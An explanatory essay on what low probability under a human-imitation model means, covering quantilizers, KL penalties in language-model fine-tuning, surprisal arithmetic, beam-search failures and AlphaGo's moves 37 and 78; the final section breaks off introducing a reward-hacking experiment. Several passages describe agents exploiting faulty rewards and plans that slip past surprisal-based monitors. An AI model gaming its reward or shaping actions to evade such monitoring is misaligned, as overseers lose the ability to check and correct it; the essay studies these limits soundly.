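# What it means for an action to be improbable under a human-imitation model

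## What is a human-imitation model, and why does it matter what it calls improbable?

A human-imitation model is a machine-learning model that predicts what a person would do next. It assigns a probability to each action the person could take in a given situation. Psychologists use such models to study decisions, and chess researchers use them to build programs that play like people. The language models behind chatbots are also first trained to predict human writing.

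AI safety researchers have also proposed using human-imitation models to restrain AI systems that pursue goals. Without restraint, such a system may find a strategy that no person would try and that does harm its designers did not foresee. These strategies should stay rare if the system has to choose among actions that the human-imitation model rates as likely, or is penalized for straying from them. The protection comes entirely from the model's low probabilities, so how well it works depends on what a low probability means.

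### From recorded behaviour to probabilities

Building such a model starts with a record of what people, called the *demonstrators*, did in many situations. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a model named Maia-3, which was trained on fast chess games that people played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. For each position, the model receives the board, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings, and predicts the move the player made. It outputs a probability distribution over the possible moves. Each move gets a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1, so one move's probability can rise only if others fall. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the moves people made.

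The main measure of the Maia chess models is how often the model's top-ranked move is the one the player chose. On 884,049 test positions, Maia-3 scored 57.1 per cent, against 52.0 per cent for the earlier Maia-2. In the other 43 per cent or so, the player made a move that Maia-3 had not ranked first. People often choose the second- or third-ranked option, so calling a move bizarre requires a finer scale than the ranking.

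*Surprisal* measures improbability as the negative logarithm of a probability. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit. An option with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with some 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They trained it to predict only the words that recorded a participant's choice, not the instructions around them. They scored Centaur by its average surprisal, which was 0.44 nats for participants whose data they had held back. That corresponds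 to a probability of about 0.64 for the choice the person made. The original Llama scored 0.58 nats, or a probability of about 0.56.

On logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur's average surprisal rose to 1.65 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.19. Some of that surprisal may come from differences in how people answer and some from the model's unfamiliarity with the task, but the average alone does not show how much comes from each.

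Both models predict one *step* (a single move or choice) at a time. A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of steps, such as a complete game or a plan that someone carries out. A step-by-step model also gives a probability for a trajectory, which is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. For a language model, a step is a token (a word or a piece of one) and a trajectory is a document. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that a language model usually gives every token some probability above zero, yet the probability of a sequence can be astronomically small.

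A model that predicts each human choice well can still drift away from anything a person would do when it continues from its own choices. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested Centaur by feeding its choices back into it. In one task, where participants choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, the simulated participants scored 54.1 on average and the real ones 52.8.

Suppose a clinic asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system draws up a plan of fifty steps made up of phone calls, letters and changes to the timetable. We can ask how probable a single step is, such as step 12 given the eleven before it, or how probable it is that a person would take the whole trajectory of fifty steps in that order.

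### Choosing from the best fraction

A human-imitation model can serve as a *base distribution*, the probability distribution over actions from which another agent selects. The *quantilizer* is an agent designed to select this way. It ranks the possible actions by a utility function, which scores how well each action serves the goal. It then keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 0.1, the actions it keeps account for 10 per cent of the imitation model's probability, however many actions that is.

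Suppose the clinic's system has five options for its first decision, and utility is how many patients shorter the list is after a month. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Base probability | Utility | Quantilizer's probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike off every patient who misses one phone call | 0.01 | 95 | 0.10 |
| Adopt a scheduling method that no clinic has tried | 0.04 | 80 | 0.40 |
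| Open on Saturdays | 0.15 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Send appointment reminders | 0.50 | 30 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The first two actions have a combined base probability of 0.05, so both fit inside the best 0.1. Dividing their base probabilities by q gives their new probabilities, 0.10 and 0.40. Opening on Saturdays straddles the cutoff because its base probability is 0.15 and only 0.05 of room is left. Under the exact definition in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019), it gets the remaining probability, 0.50. No action can end up with more than 1/q times its base probability.

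The value of q determines where the agent falls between imitation and optimization. At q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, which in the table takes about 27 patients off the list in an average month. At q = 0.1 the average is 66.5. As q approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest utility. In this small example it already does so at q = 0.01, because striking patients off fills the whole fraction.

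Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. *Quantilization*, an index of LessWrong forum posts, dates her first post on the subject to 28 September. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the longer treatment, gives her example of a base distribution: a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

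Taylor was looking for an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. If such an agent is told to make money on the stock market, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash, because crashes are not part of its utility function. The *cost* of an action is the harm it does that the utility function leaves out. In the table, a patient who needed treatment and lost a place on the list is a cost, but that patient counts as a success in the utility column.

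The base distribution is meant to make harmful actions unlikely even when the utility function fails to penalize them. In MIRI's example, a system that has to reduce cancer rates could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If the base distribution gives that strategy a very low probability, a quantilizer will seldom choose it, however well it scores. Taylor also proved that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of relying on the base distribution. How reassuring this is depends on how improbable the harmful action is under the base distribution. The clinic's quantilizer strikes patients off one time in ten, but if the base probability had been one in a million, it would have done so at most once in 100,000.

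Carey tested the idea on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately faulty rewards, ranking human demonstrations by the faulty reward and training imitation models on the highest-ranked fraction. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to hop along but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized the reward leaned forward and fell over. The resulting quantilizers got higher true scores than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

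The worry about the proposal is that excellent new strategies are also bizarre. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 in their second game, which commentators had taken for a mistake. In the table, the untried scheduling method also has a low base probability, and the quantilizer multiplies it by ten, just as it does for the harmful action. An action can have a low probability because people considered it and judged it wrong, or because it never occurred to them, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

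MIRI accepted from the outset that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of a very capable system as well as the risks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) goes further, concluding that a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful than the model it samples from. That is too strong as a general rule, since opening on Saturdays is more useful than sending reminders and is also harmless. The claim is more convincing near the top of the ranking, where the useful actions and the harmful ones are all improbable.

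### The same idea in language models

*Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a practical design. A close relative of it, however, is common in the training of language models. After a model has learned to predict human text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward function is often a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, and training can find answers that exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the typical remedy. Training maximizes

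average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the reference model is often the one that developers fine-tuned on example answers. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, over what an agent does, of the logarithm of the *probability ratio*, which is the agent's probability of an action divided by the base distribution's probability of it. The clinic's quantilizer at q = 0.1 is about 2.5 bits from its base distribution by this measure, and an agent that always strikes patients off is about 6.6 bits away.

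Developers often estimate the penalty token by token, but they usually give the reward once, for the finished answer. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 1/1,000 and the trained model gives it 1/2, the ratio is 500, and that token adds about 9 bits to the estimated penalty.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, treat quantilization as a closely related approach. They explain the divergence by imagining an observer who sees a series of actions and wonders whether the agent or the base distribution produced them. If the agent did, the divergence is the amount of evidence for the agent that the observer should expect to get. They wrote that all leading language models were trained with a penalty on this divergence, but practice has since become more mixed. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 that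 got better performance without the penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical and says that removing it is often unwise, because the range of possible answers is enormous and rewards are sparse.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) raises the worry about new strategies in this field too. It points out that the penalty on a token grows without limit as the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, so training avoids tokens that may lead to new ways of reasoning. In its experiments, models improved more on the mathematics benchmark MATH when they trained without the penalty, but the penalty helped them stay factual and keep their confidence in line with their accuracy.

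Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derived the quantilizer under another name. They started from a common procedure that draws N answers from a reference model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. As N grows, this procedure increasingly picks answers that the reward model has overrated. Sriraman and Block added a penalty that applies only where the new policy makes an answer more than M times as probable as the reference model does. They proved that the best policy under this penalty is to sample from the reference model's top 1/M of answers, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. A close approximation is easy to run. With M = 10, one draws 1,000 answers and returns one of the 100 highest-scoring at random.

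### Four questions about one word

Suppose that someone now describes the clinic's fifty-step plan as improbable under the human-imitation model.

- Is the improbable thing one of the steps, or the whole trajectory?
- Is the low probability the model's estimate, or a fact about how often people do this?
- Which person is the probability about: someone drawn at random from all the demonstrators, or an experienced manager of clinics?
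- Does it belong to this exact plan, with these fifty steps in this order, or to every plan that would shorten the list as well?

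## How can a plan be nearly impossible when every step in it is ordinary?

A long plan has a tiny probability because it multiplies many ordinary ones. The rule for multiplying them is called the *chain rule*:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given". No factor can exceed 1, so adding steps can never make a trajectory more probable. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprisals, so the surprisal of the whole trajectory, in bits, is the sum of the surprisals of its steps.

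Suppose each of the fifty steps in the clinic's plan offers a usual option and a *favourable* one, which does more to shorten the waiting list. At step 12, for instance, the usual option might be a standard letter and the favourable one a phone call. A person takes the favourable option with probability 0.2 at every step, whatever happened at the earlier steps. These numbers are invented, and real decisions would depend on one another.

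The usual option has a surprisal of 0.32 bits. The favourable one has 2.32 bits, 2 bits more, because it is a quarter as probable. Someone who takes all fifty steps will choose the favourable option about ten times. But a particular trajectory of that kind, with phone calls at steps 3, 8, 12 and seven other specified steps, has a probability of 0.2¹⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1.4 in 100 billion.

| Trajectory | Probability | Surprisal | Difference from the average |
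|---|---|---|---|
| No favourable step | 1 in 70,000 | 16 bits | −20 bits |
| 10 favourable steps, at specified places | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 36 bits | 0 |
| 20 favourable steps, at specified places | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 56 bits | +20 bits |
| 50 favourable steps | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁵ | 116 bits | +80 bits |

The most probable trajectory has no favourable steps, and even it occurs only once in about 70,000 tries. If the clinic rejected every plan with a probability below one in a million, it would accept only plans with at most one favourable step and turn away about 9,998 of every 10,000 plans that people carry out.

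### The typical set

Each trajectory with ten favourable steps is rare because about 10.3 billion such trajectories share 14 per cent of the probability. The roughly 3.7 trillion trajectories with between 5 and 15 favourable steps account for 95 per cent of the probability, but they make up only a third of one per cent of all possible trajectories.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, found the general pattern, now called the *asymptotic equipartition property*. It concerns the *entropy* H, which is the average surprisal of a step. In the clinic's case H is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72 bits. For a long trajectory of n steps, the total surprisal is almost certain to be close to nH. The *typical set* collects the trajectories for which this holds within a chosen tolerance ε, so that their probabilities lie between

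2^(−n(H + ε)) and 2^(−n(H − ε)).

However small ε is, the total probability of this set approaches 1 as n grows, because the law of large numbers brings the average surprisal per step closer to its expected value of 0.72 bits. The average usually differs from that value by about 0.11 bits over fifty steps and about 0.011 bits over 5,000.

Typical trajectories are equally probable only in a loose sense, despite the term "equipartition." A trajectory with 5 favourable steps is about a million times as probable as one with 15, although both are within 0.2 bits per step of the average.

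The most probable trajectory lies outside the typical set, because people very rarely do the most common thing fifty times in a row. As a rough comparison, the chess model Maia-3 correctly predicts a player's move 57.1 per cent of the time. If that were an independent chance at every move, a player would make the model's first-ranked move 40 times in a row about once in five billion attempts.

The low probability of a long plan means little unless it is compared with the surprisal expected at that length. An ordinary trajectory of about 161 steps would have a surprisal of 116 bits, but the average for fifty steps is only 36. The all-favourable plan has 116 bits in fifty steps, which is 80 above the average. Only about one trajectory in a thousand of that length exceeds the average by 20 bits or more.

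The property also holds for many processes whose steps depend on one another, if their statistics stay the same over time and one long sample is representative of the whole. A mixture of different people fails the second condition, because a long record of one person's choices does not represent everyone else's.

### How improbable is an ordinary page?

Language models let us assign probabilities to real behaviour. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on text that first appeared around July 2026, to reduce the risk that the models had seen it in training. It treated each model as a program for compressing files. An ideal code built on a model's probabilities stores a text in a number of bits equal to the text's surprisal, so better prediction makes smaller files.

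One of the strongest models they tested, Gemma-4-31B, could compress news articles to 7.46 per cent of their original size. That is about 0.60 bits of surprisal per byte, and a byte holds one ordinary English character. Suppose that a page is 3,000 bytes long, or roughly 500 words. The results for four kinds of text then imply these figures:

| Kind of text | Surprisal per byte | Surprisal of a page | Probability of that exact page |
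|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 0.73 bits | 2,200 bits | about 10⁻⁶⁶³ |
| News | 0.60 bits | 1,790 bits | about 10⁻⁵³⁹ |
| English encyclopedia | 0.56 bits | 1,675 bits | about 10⁻⁵⁰⁴ |
| Python code | 0.33 bits | 996 bits | about 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

The page of news need not contain anything a reader would find odd. Its tokens are about as surprising as the clinic's favourable steps. At four to five characters each, they average between 2.4 and 3 bits, or a probability between 1 in 5 and 1 in 8. Over the hundreds of tokens on the page, these probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁵³⁹.

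The page of fiction has about 410 bits more surprisal than the page of news, only because fiction is harder to predict. That difference is five times the excess surprisal of the all-favourable plan, so the expected surprisal has to come from the same kind of behaviour as the trajectory being examined.

It also has to come from the same model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, and disclosed figures for OpenAI's own. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the quantity on OpenAI's chart, log-perplexity, is the average surprisal per token in nats, measured on code that OpenAI had held back. According to a second-hand summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a much later model. At those averages,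 a file of 1,000 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁰ under the older model and 10⁻³³⁰ under the newer one, so the same file would be about 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable under the newer model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, some seven times faster than before. At that rate, the surprisal of the 1,000-token file would fall by about 225 bits in a year. A fixed limit, such as "reject anything above 1,500 bits", would soon allow things its designers meant it to reject.

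Even with one model and one kind of text, average surprisal tends to fall as a text goes on. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four language models to measure how surprising each new token was in long passages of English. On web text, the average kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Tan and colleagues found the same tendency in scientific papers. For Qwen3-8B-Base, surprisal was about 400 bits per page lower between the 16th and 32nd kilobytes of a paper than in the second kilobyte. Multiplying a single average by the length of the text would therefore overstate how surprising the later pages should be.

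We can get a better expectation from the model itself by averaging the surprisal of all the options at each step, weighted by the model's probabilities, and adding up these averages over the trajectory. Scheibner and colleagues compared this kind of expectation with the surprisal of real text. The two agreed closely for three of the four models once there was plenty of preceding text. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the expectation was consistently too low, so ordinary human writing would look somewhat too surprising under that model.

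### Rare steps and strange wholes

Dividing the total by the number of steps makes trajectories of different lengths easier to compare, but it can hide a single bizarre step. Suppose that at one of the clinic's fifty steps, a person has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the entire waiting list. A plan that includes the deletion and takes the usual option at the other 49 steps totals 35.7 bits, with 19.9 from the deletion and 15.8 from the rest. This is slightly less than the 36.1 bits of an ordinary plan. Neither the total nor the average reveals the deletion, because the other 49 steps are predictable enough to offset its improbability.

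Real text has plenty of predictable steps like these. Scheibner and colleagues found that a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain as a passage goes on, but a long tail of surprising tokens remains, so the average describes neither group well.

Checking each step separately would catch the deletion but miss the all-favourable plan. Every step in that plan has a probability of 0.2, and nobody would question a clinic manager for making one phone call instead of sending a letter, so only the combination of steps is strange. This problem is familiar from discussions of quantilizers, since an agent that selects each step separately can put together a plan that people would almost never produce.

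A monitor that checked both the steps and the total would catch both plans, but it would still miss some bad ones. Suppose that the ten phone calls in an otherwise ordinary plan all go to the patients who complain the loudest, while sicker patients get letters. The plan's surprisal is 36 bits, exactly the average, because under the model's assumptions any ten steps are as likely to be the phone calls as any other ten. Whether a trajectory belongs to the typical set depends only on its probability, not on what it does.

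### When the most probable output is empty

Research on machine translation found a problem with assuming that the safest way to use an imitation model is to follow its most probable trajectory. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, but there are far too many to check one by one. Translation systems therefore used beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only a handful of promising beginnings at each stage.

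Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. By the chain rule, adding a word can never raise a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They ran it on 2,169 sentences from an English–German test set. For 51.8 per cent of them, the model's most probable translation was the empty string.

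Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation. It also failed to find the most probable output for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and these failures kept the system usable. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, beam search scored 30.3 and the exact search 2.1. A larger and better model still ranked the empty string first for 25.8 per cent of sentences. Long sentences were the worst affected, and the top translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

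Part of the explanation is that a long sentence has many acceptable translations, which have to share the probability. If a translation has 40 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. An empty string with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would be more probable than that translation. But a system that drew its translations at random from the same model would produce the empty string only once in 5,000 times.

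The rest is a fault in the model, since competent translators do not leave one sentence in 5,000 blank. Stahlberg and Byrne considered it a serious error and found no simple fix. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many were still far too short. Ranking translations by average log-probability per token corrected the lengths, but exact search then scored slightly below beam search on the subset of sentences they tested. Two years later, *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still described the empty string as commonly the highest-scoring output and proposed a way to evaluate model errors separately from search errors.

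Those were specialised translation systems, and today's language models are much better predictors, but the same arithmetic applies. If the clinic's system could end its plan at any point, the most probable plan might well be to do nothing, even if almost every manager does something. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it draws at random from the actions it keeps rather than choosing the most probable one.

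### Sharpening the steps or the whole

*Sharpening* is intermediate between random sampling and always taking the most probable output. It makes probable options more probable and improbable ones less so, usually by raising each probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Sharpening the probabilities of each step gives different results from sharpening the probabilities of complete trajectories.

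Suppose a two-step plan begins with either a phone call or a letter. The phone call has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. The letter has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, so each complete plan beginning with the letter has a probability of 0.2. The letter is the more probable first step, but the most probable complete plan begins with the phone call. With α = 2, sharpening the first step lowers the phone call's probability to 0.31, while sharpening the complete plans raises it to 0.57.

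The two methods give the same result in the fifty-step example because its steps are independent. With α = 4, either one would cut the probability of a favourable option from 0.2 to about 0.004. The plan with no favourable steps would then occur 82 per cent of the time, instead of once in 70,000. Sharpening can remove almost all the useful initiative from a plan while making it more probable under the human-imitation model.

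In some tasks, however, the more probable outputs are also the better ones. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested both kinds of sharpening on language models solving problems. Sharpening token by token is easy to do by sampling at a low temperature. Sharpening whole answers exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated it by repeated revision. Their program writes a draft, picks a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then compares the probabilities of the two complete versions, corrects for how likely the model is to propose each, and decides at random whether to keep the new one, with odds that favour the more probable version.

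They set α to 4 and built the answers in blocks of 192 tokens. They estimated that the procedure generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For comparison, they trained the same models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA) for two of their three models.

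| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Sharpened by token | Sharpened by whole answer | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
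| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Sharpening whole answers beat sharpening token by token in every row, and also on all three tests with the third model. But on AlpacaEval, which rates replies to general requests, Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better when sharpened token by token.

The gain suggests that the probability of a whole answer contains useful information that the next token's probability lacks. A token can be probable because many continuations follow it, even if each continuation is improbable. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the sharpened and original distributions differ mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain about the next token. At most other points, the next token is nearly certain.

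These results do not contradict the translation experiment, because Karan and Du did not search for the most probable answer. They warned that maximizing probability does not necessarily give the best reasoning. An intermediate value of α worked best in their tests, although performance changed little for values above 2.

### When actions vary continuously

So far every step has been a choice from a list. But the clinic could also set an appointment to any length, including fractions of a minute, and then each exact length has a probability of zero. A model of such choices gives a *density* instead, which is a probability per unit. Its value depends on the unit, so a density of 0.05 per minute is the same as 3 per hour.

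Changing from minutes to hours multiplies every density by the same factor, but other changes alter which actions look improbable. Suppose that managers choose appointment lengths evenly between 10 and 30 minutes. The density is 0.05 per minute throughout, so a 10-minute appointment looks no more unusual than a 30-minute one. The same choices can be described by the number of patients seen per hour, which runs from 6 down to 2. The density is then about 0.08 at 6 patients per hour and 0.75 at 2, so a 10-minute appointment looks one-ninth as probable as a 30-minute one.

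Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue from this kind of dependence in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a flawless model's densities cannot identify abnormal cases without further assumptions. Someone has to choose the relevant description of the action. The probability of a range does not depend on that choice. In the example, the chance of an appointment between 10 and 11 minutes is 5 per cent under either description. The ratio of an agent's probability density to that of its base distribution is also unaffected, because changing the description multiplies both densities at a given action by the same factor.

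## Does a low estimate mean that no human would or could do it?

The calculations for the clinic's plan assumed that the model's probabilities match what people do, but a real model can be wrong about people. Even a correct probability describes what people tend to do in particular circumstances, not the limit of what they can do. We therefore need to distinguish three quantities: the model's *estimate*, the *frequency* with which real people take the action in that situation, and the action's *reachability*, meaning the chance that people would get to it with more time, better tools or more attempts.

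Suppose that at step 20 of the plan, the system proposes merging the doctors' separate waiting lists into one, and the human-imitation model gives this a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a million managers reached the same point, perhaps 500 of them, or 1 in 2,000, would merge the lists. With these invented numbers, the model's estimate is five times too low. If each manager also had a free week and a program that simulates queues, perhaps a third of them would merge the lists. Neither the estimate nor the 1 in 2,000 frequency shows how much more likely managers would be to do this with the extra time and software.

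Other improbable actions are impossible for humans. No manager could read 40,000 patient records in a minute, however often they tried. A good model would give that action a low probability too, so a reader could not tell it apart from merging the lists by the probability alone.

### What many attempts can do

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is

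1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each independent attempt, the chance that it occurs at least once passes one half at about 6,900 attempts. So even if we would never expect the action from a particular manager, at least one of 100,000 managers facing the same decision is almost certain to take it.

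The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which we can't infer from an estimate of 1 in 10,000. If every manager has that chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one merge is 63 per cent whether 10,000 managers try once or one manager tries 10,000 times. But perhaps one manager in 10,000 always merges the lists and the others never do. Then asking 10,000 managers still gives a 63 per cent chance, while asking the same manager 10,000 times gives a chance of 1 in 10,000. The estimate could also reflect uncertainty about how managers behave, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that all of them would merge the lists and otherwise none would. In that case, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000 however many attempts there are and whoever makes them.

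More attempts also help only if someone can recognise the good one. If ten thousand managers each write a plan, someone has to notice which one is worth copying. Thinking for longer differs from making more attempts because it can raise p itself.

### Moves 37 and 78

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. After the match, Google, which owned AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, announced that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

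A human can still play a move with an estimated chance of 1 in 10,000, as Lee Sedol did with move 78. A description of move 37 quoted by Google Arts & Culture gives the same figure directly after claiming that "no experienced human player would ever have played it", but the figure doesn't support "ever". Move 37 also didn't require any ability that people lack. Players before AlphaGo had just seen no good reason to play there. They can copy the move now that they have seen it work, so a figure based on games from before 2016 may not describe players today.

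The figure probably came from the part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The paper appeared about six weeks before the match. They trained a neural network to predict each player's next move in games from KGS, an online Go server, much as the chess model Maia-3 was trained. The full collection held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on that server, mostly strong amateurs. They held back a million positions as a test, and the best version predicted the player's move 57.0 per cent of the time. A network of the size AlphaGo used in its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui was right 55.4 per cent of the time.

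These percentages don't show whether moves far down the network's list, with estimates near 1 in 10,000, occurred about once in 10,000 times.

Neither Google's announcement nor Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo*, which repeats both numbers, includes the method behind the published figure. DeepMind may have changed the network in the five months between the two matches. AlphaGo's search also rescaled the network's probabilities, which alters small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, and the figure could come from before or after that rescaling. It may be a rounded number or an upper limit. In a Go forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a player called Uberdude recalled an interview in which DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had put move 78 at less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude guessed that the number came from the human-move network. If that guess is right, "a human"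 probably meant someone like the strong amateurs on KGS, who are a poor guide to one of the best professionals in the world with two hours on his clock.

The network's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with Lee's own explanation, which makes the move sound far from improbable. According to a second-hand account in Gigaom's *AI Minute*, he stared at the board for a long time and later said he chose the move because he could not see any other. The estimate and the explanation reflect different states of knowledge. The network was predicting what some strong player would do in that position, whereas Lee had already looked at the alternatives and ruled them out, which made the remaining move close to certain for him.

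At the press briefing, the professional player Michael Redmond called move 78 brilliant and said it would surprise most players (Lee and Park, 2017, *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*). *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that a day later, after a careful review, he was convinced the move did not actually work, although it had led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake. If he was right, some strong players might have considered the move and rejected it for good reason. The low estimate would then reflect sound judgement as well as lack of imagination, even though the move won the game.

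The estimate may also have contributed to AlphaGo's mistake. As Silver and colleagues explain, AlphaGo looked ahead by playing out many continuations, and it chose which move to examine next by adding a bonus to each move's estimated value. The bonus was proportional to the move's predicted probability and shrank each time the search returned to the move. Before either was examined, a move with a probability of 0.5 got 5,000 times the bonus of a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could therefore have examined Lee's reply very little before he played it. The same mechanism allowed it to find move 37, because a move's estimated value could make up for a small bonus if it stayed high as the search continued.

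Move 78 does not prove that the estimate was wrong, even though the only person known to have faced that decision took the 1-in-10,000 option. We are discussing that move because it was remarkable. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the chance that the player chooses one of those 200 is 2 per cent. Lee made a little over 500 moves in the match, so at that rate we would expect him to play about ten such moves even if every estimate were exactly right, and most of them would be forgettable.

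### When the model lacks the skill

Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, described a case where an imitation model gives a low probability to something people do all the time. In it, a person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system can't solve them the way the person does and may instead test huge numbers of combinations. If the system trains a model to imitate how the person fills in the grid, that model will usually fail to solve the puzzle because it can't reproduce the reasoning that leads from one digit to the next.

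Invented numbers show how large the error can get. Suppose the puzzle has 50 empty squares and the imitation model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 at each one, provided that the earlier digits are correct. The complete solution then has a probability of about 1 in 70,000, the same as the clinic's plan with no favourable steps. If the person solves nine such puzzles out of ten, the estimate is some 60,000 times too low. Yet the model seems fairly accurate when we test it one square at a time. Its surprisal at each correct digit is only 0.32 bits, compared with nearly zero for a model that could follow the person's reasoning.

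If the model can't work out which digit is right, spreading its probability over several digits is sensible. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the model's uncertainty that humans hardly ever solve Sudoku puzzles.

Taylor pointed out that a quantilizer using this model as its base distribution would be unlikely to solve the puzzle unless its designers allowed very strong optimization. A penalty that is less strict about individual actions, such as one on KL divergence, could let the system solve the puzzle, but there would be little guarantee that it would solve it the way a human would.

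Something similar may explain AlphaGo's low estimate for move 78. The human-move network processed a position in a few milliseconds without looking ahead, whereas Lee could work through long sequences of replies. Such a network should be least accurate on moves that people find by calculation. Specifying that the player is an expert, where a model allows this, would help only if the model could also compute what an expert would see.

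### The teacher who said nothing

An estimate can also be too high. Cohen and colleagues looked for this error in a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines, and a copy they trained further by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, another model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter exchanges left room for more replies and more rewards.

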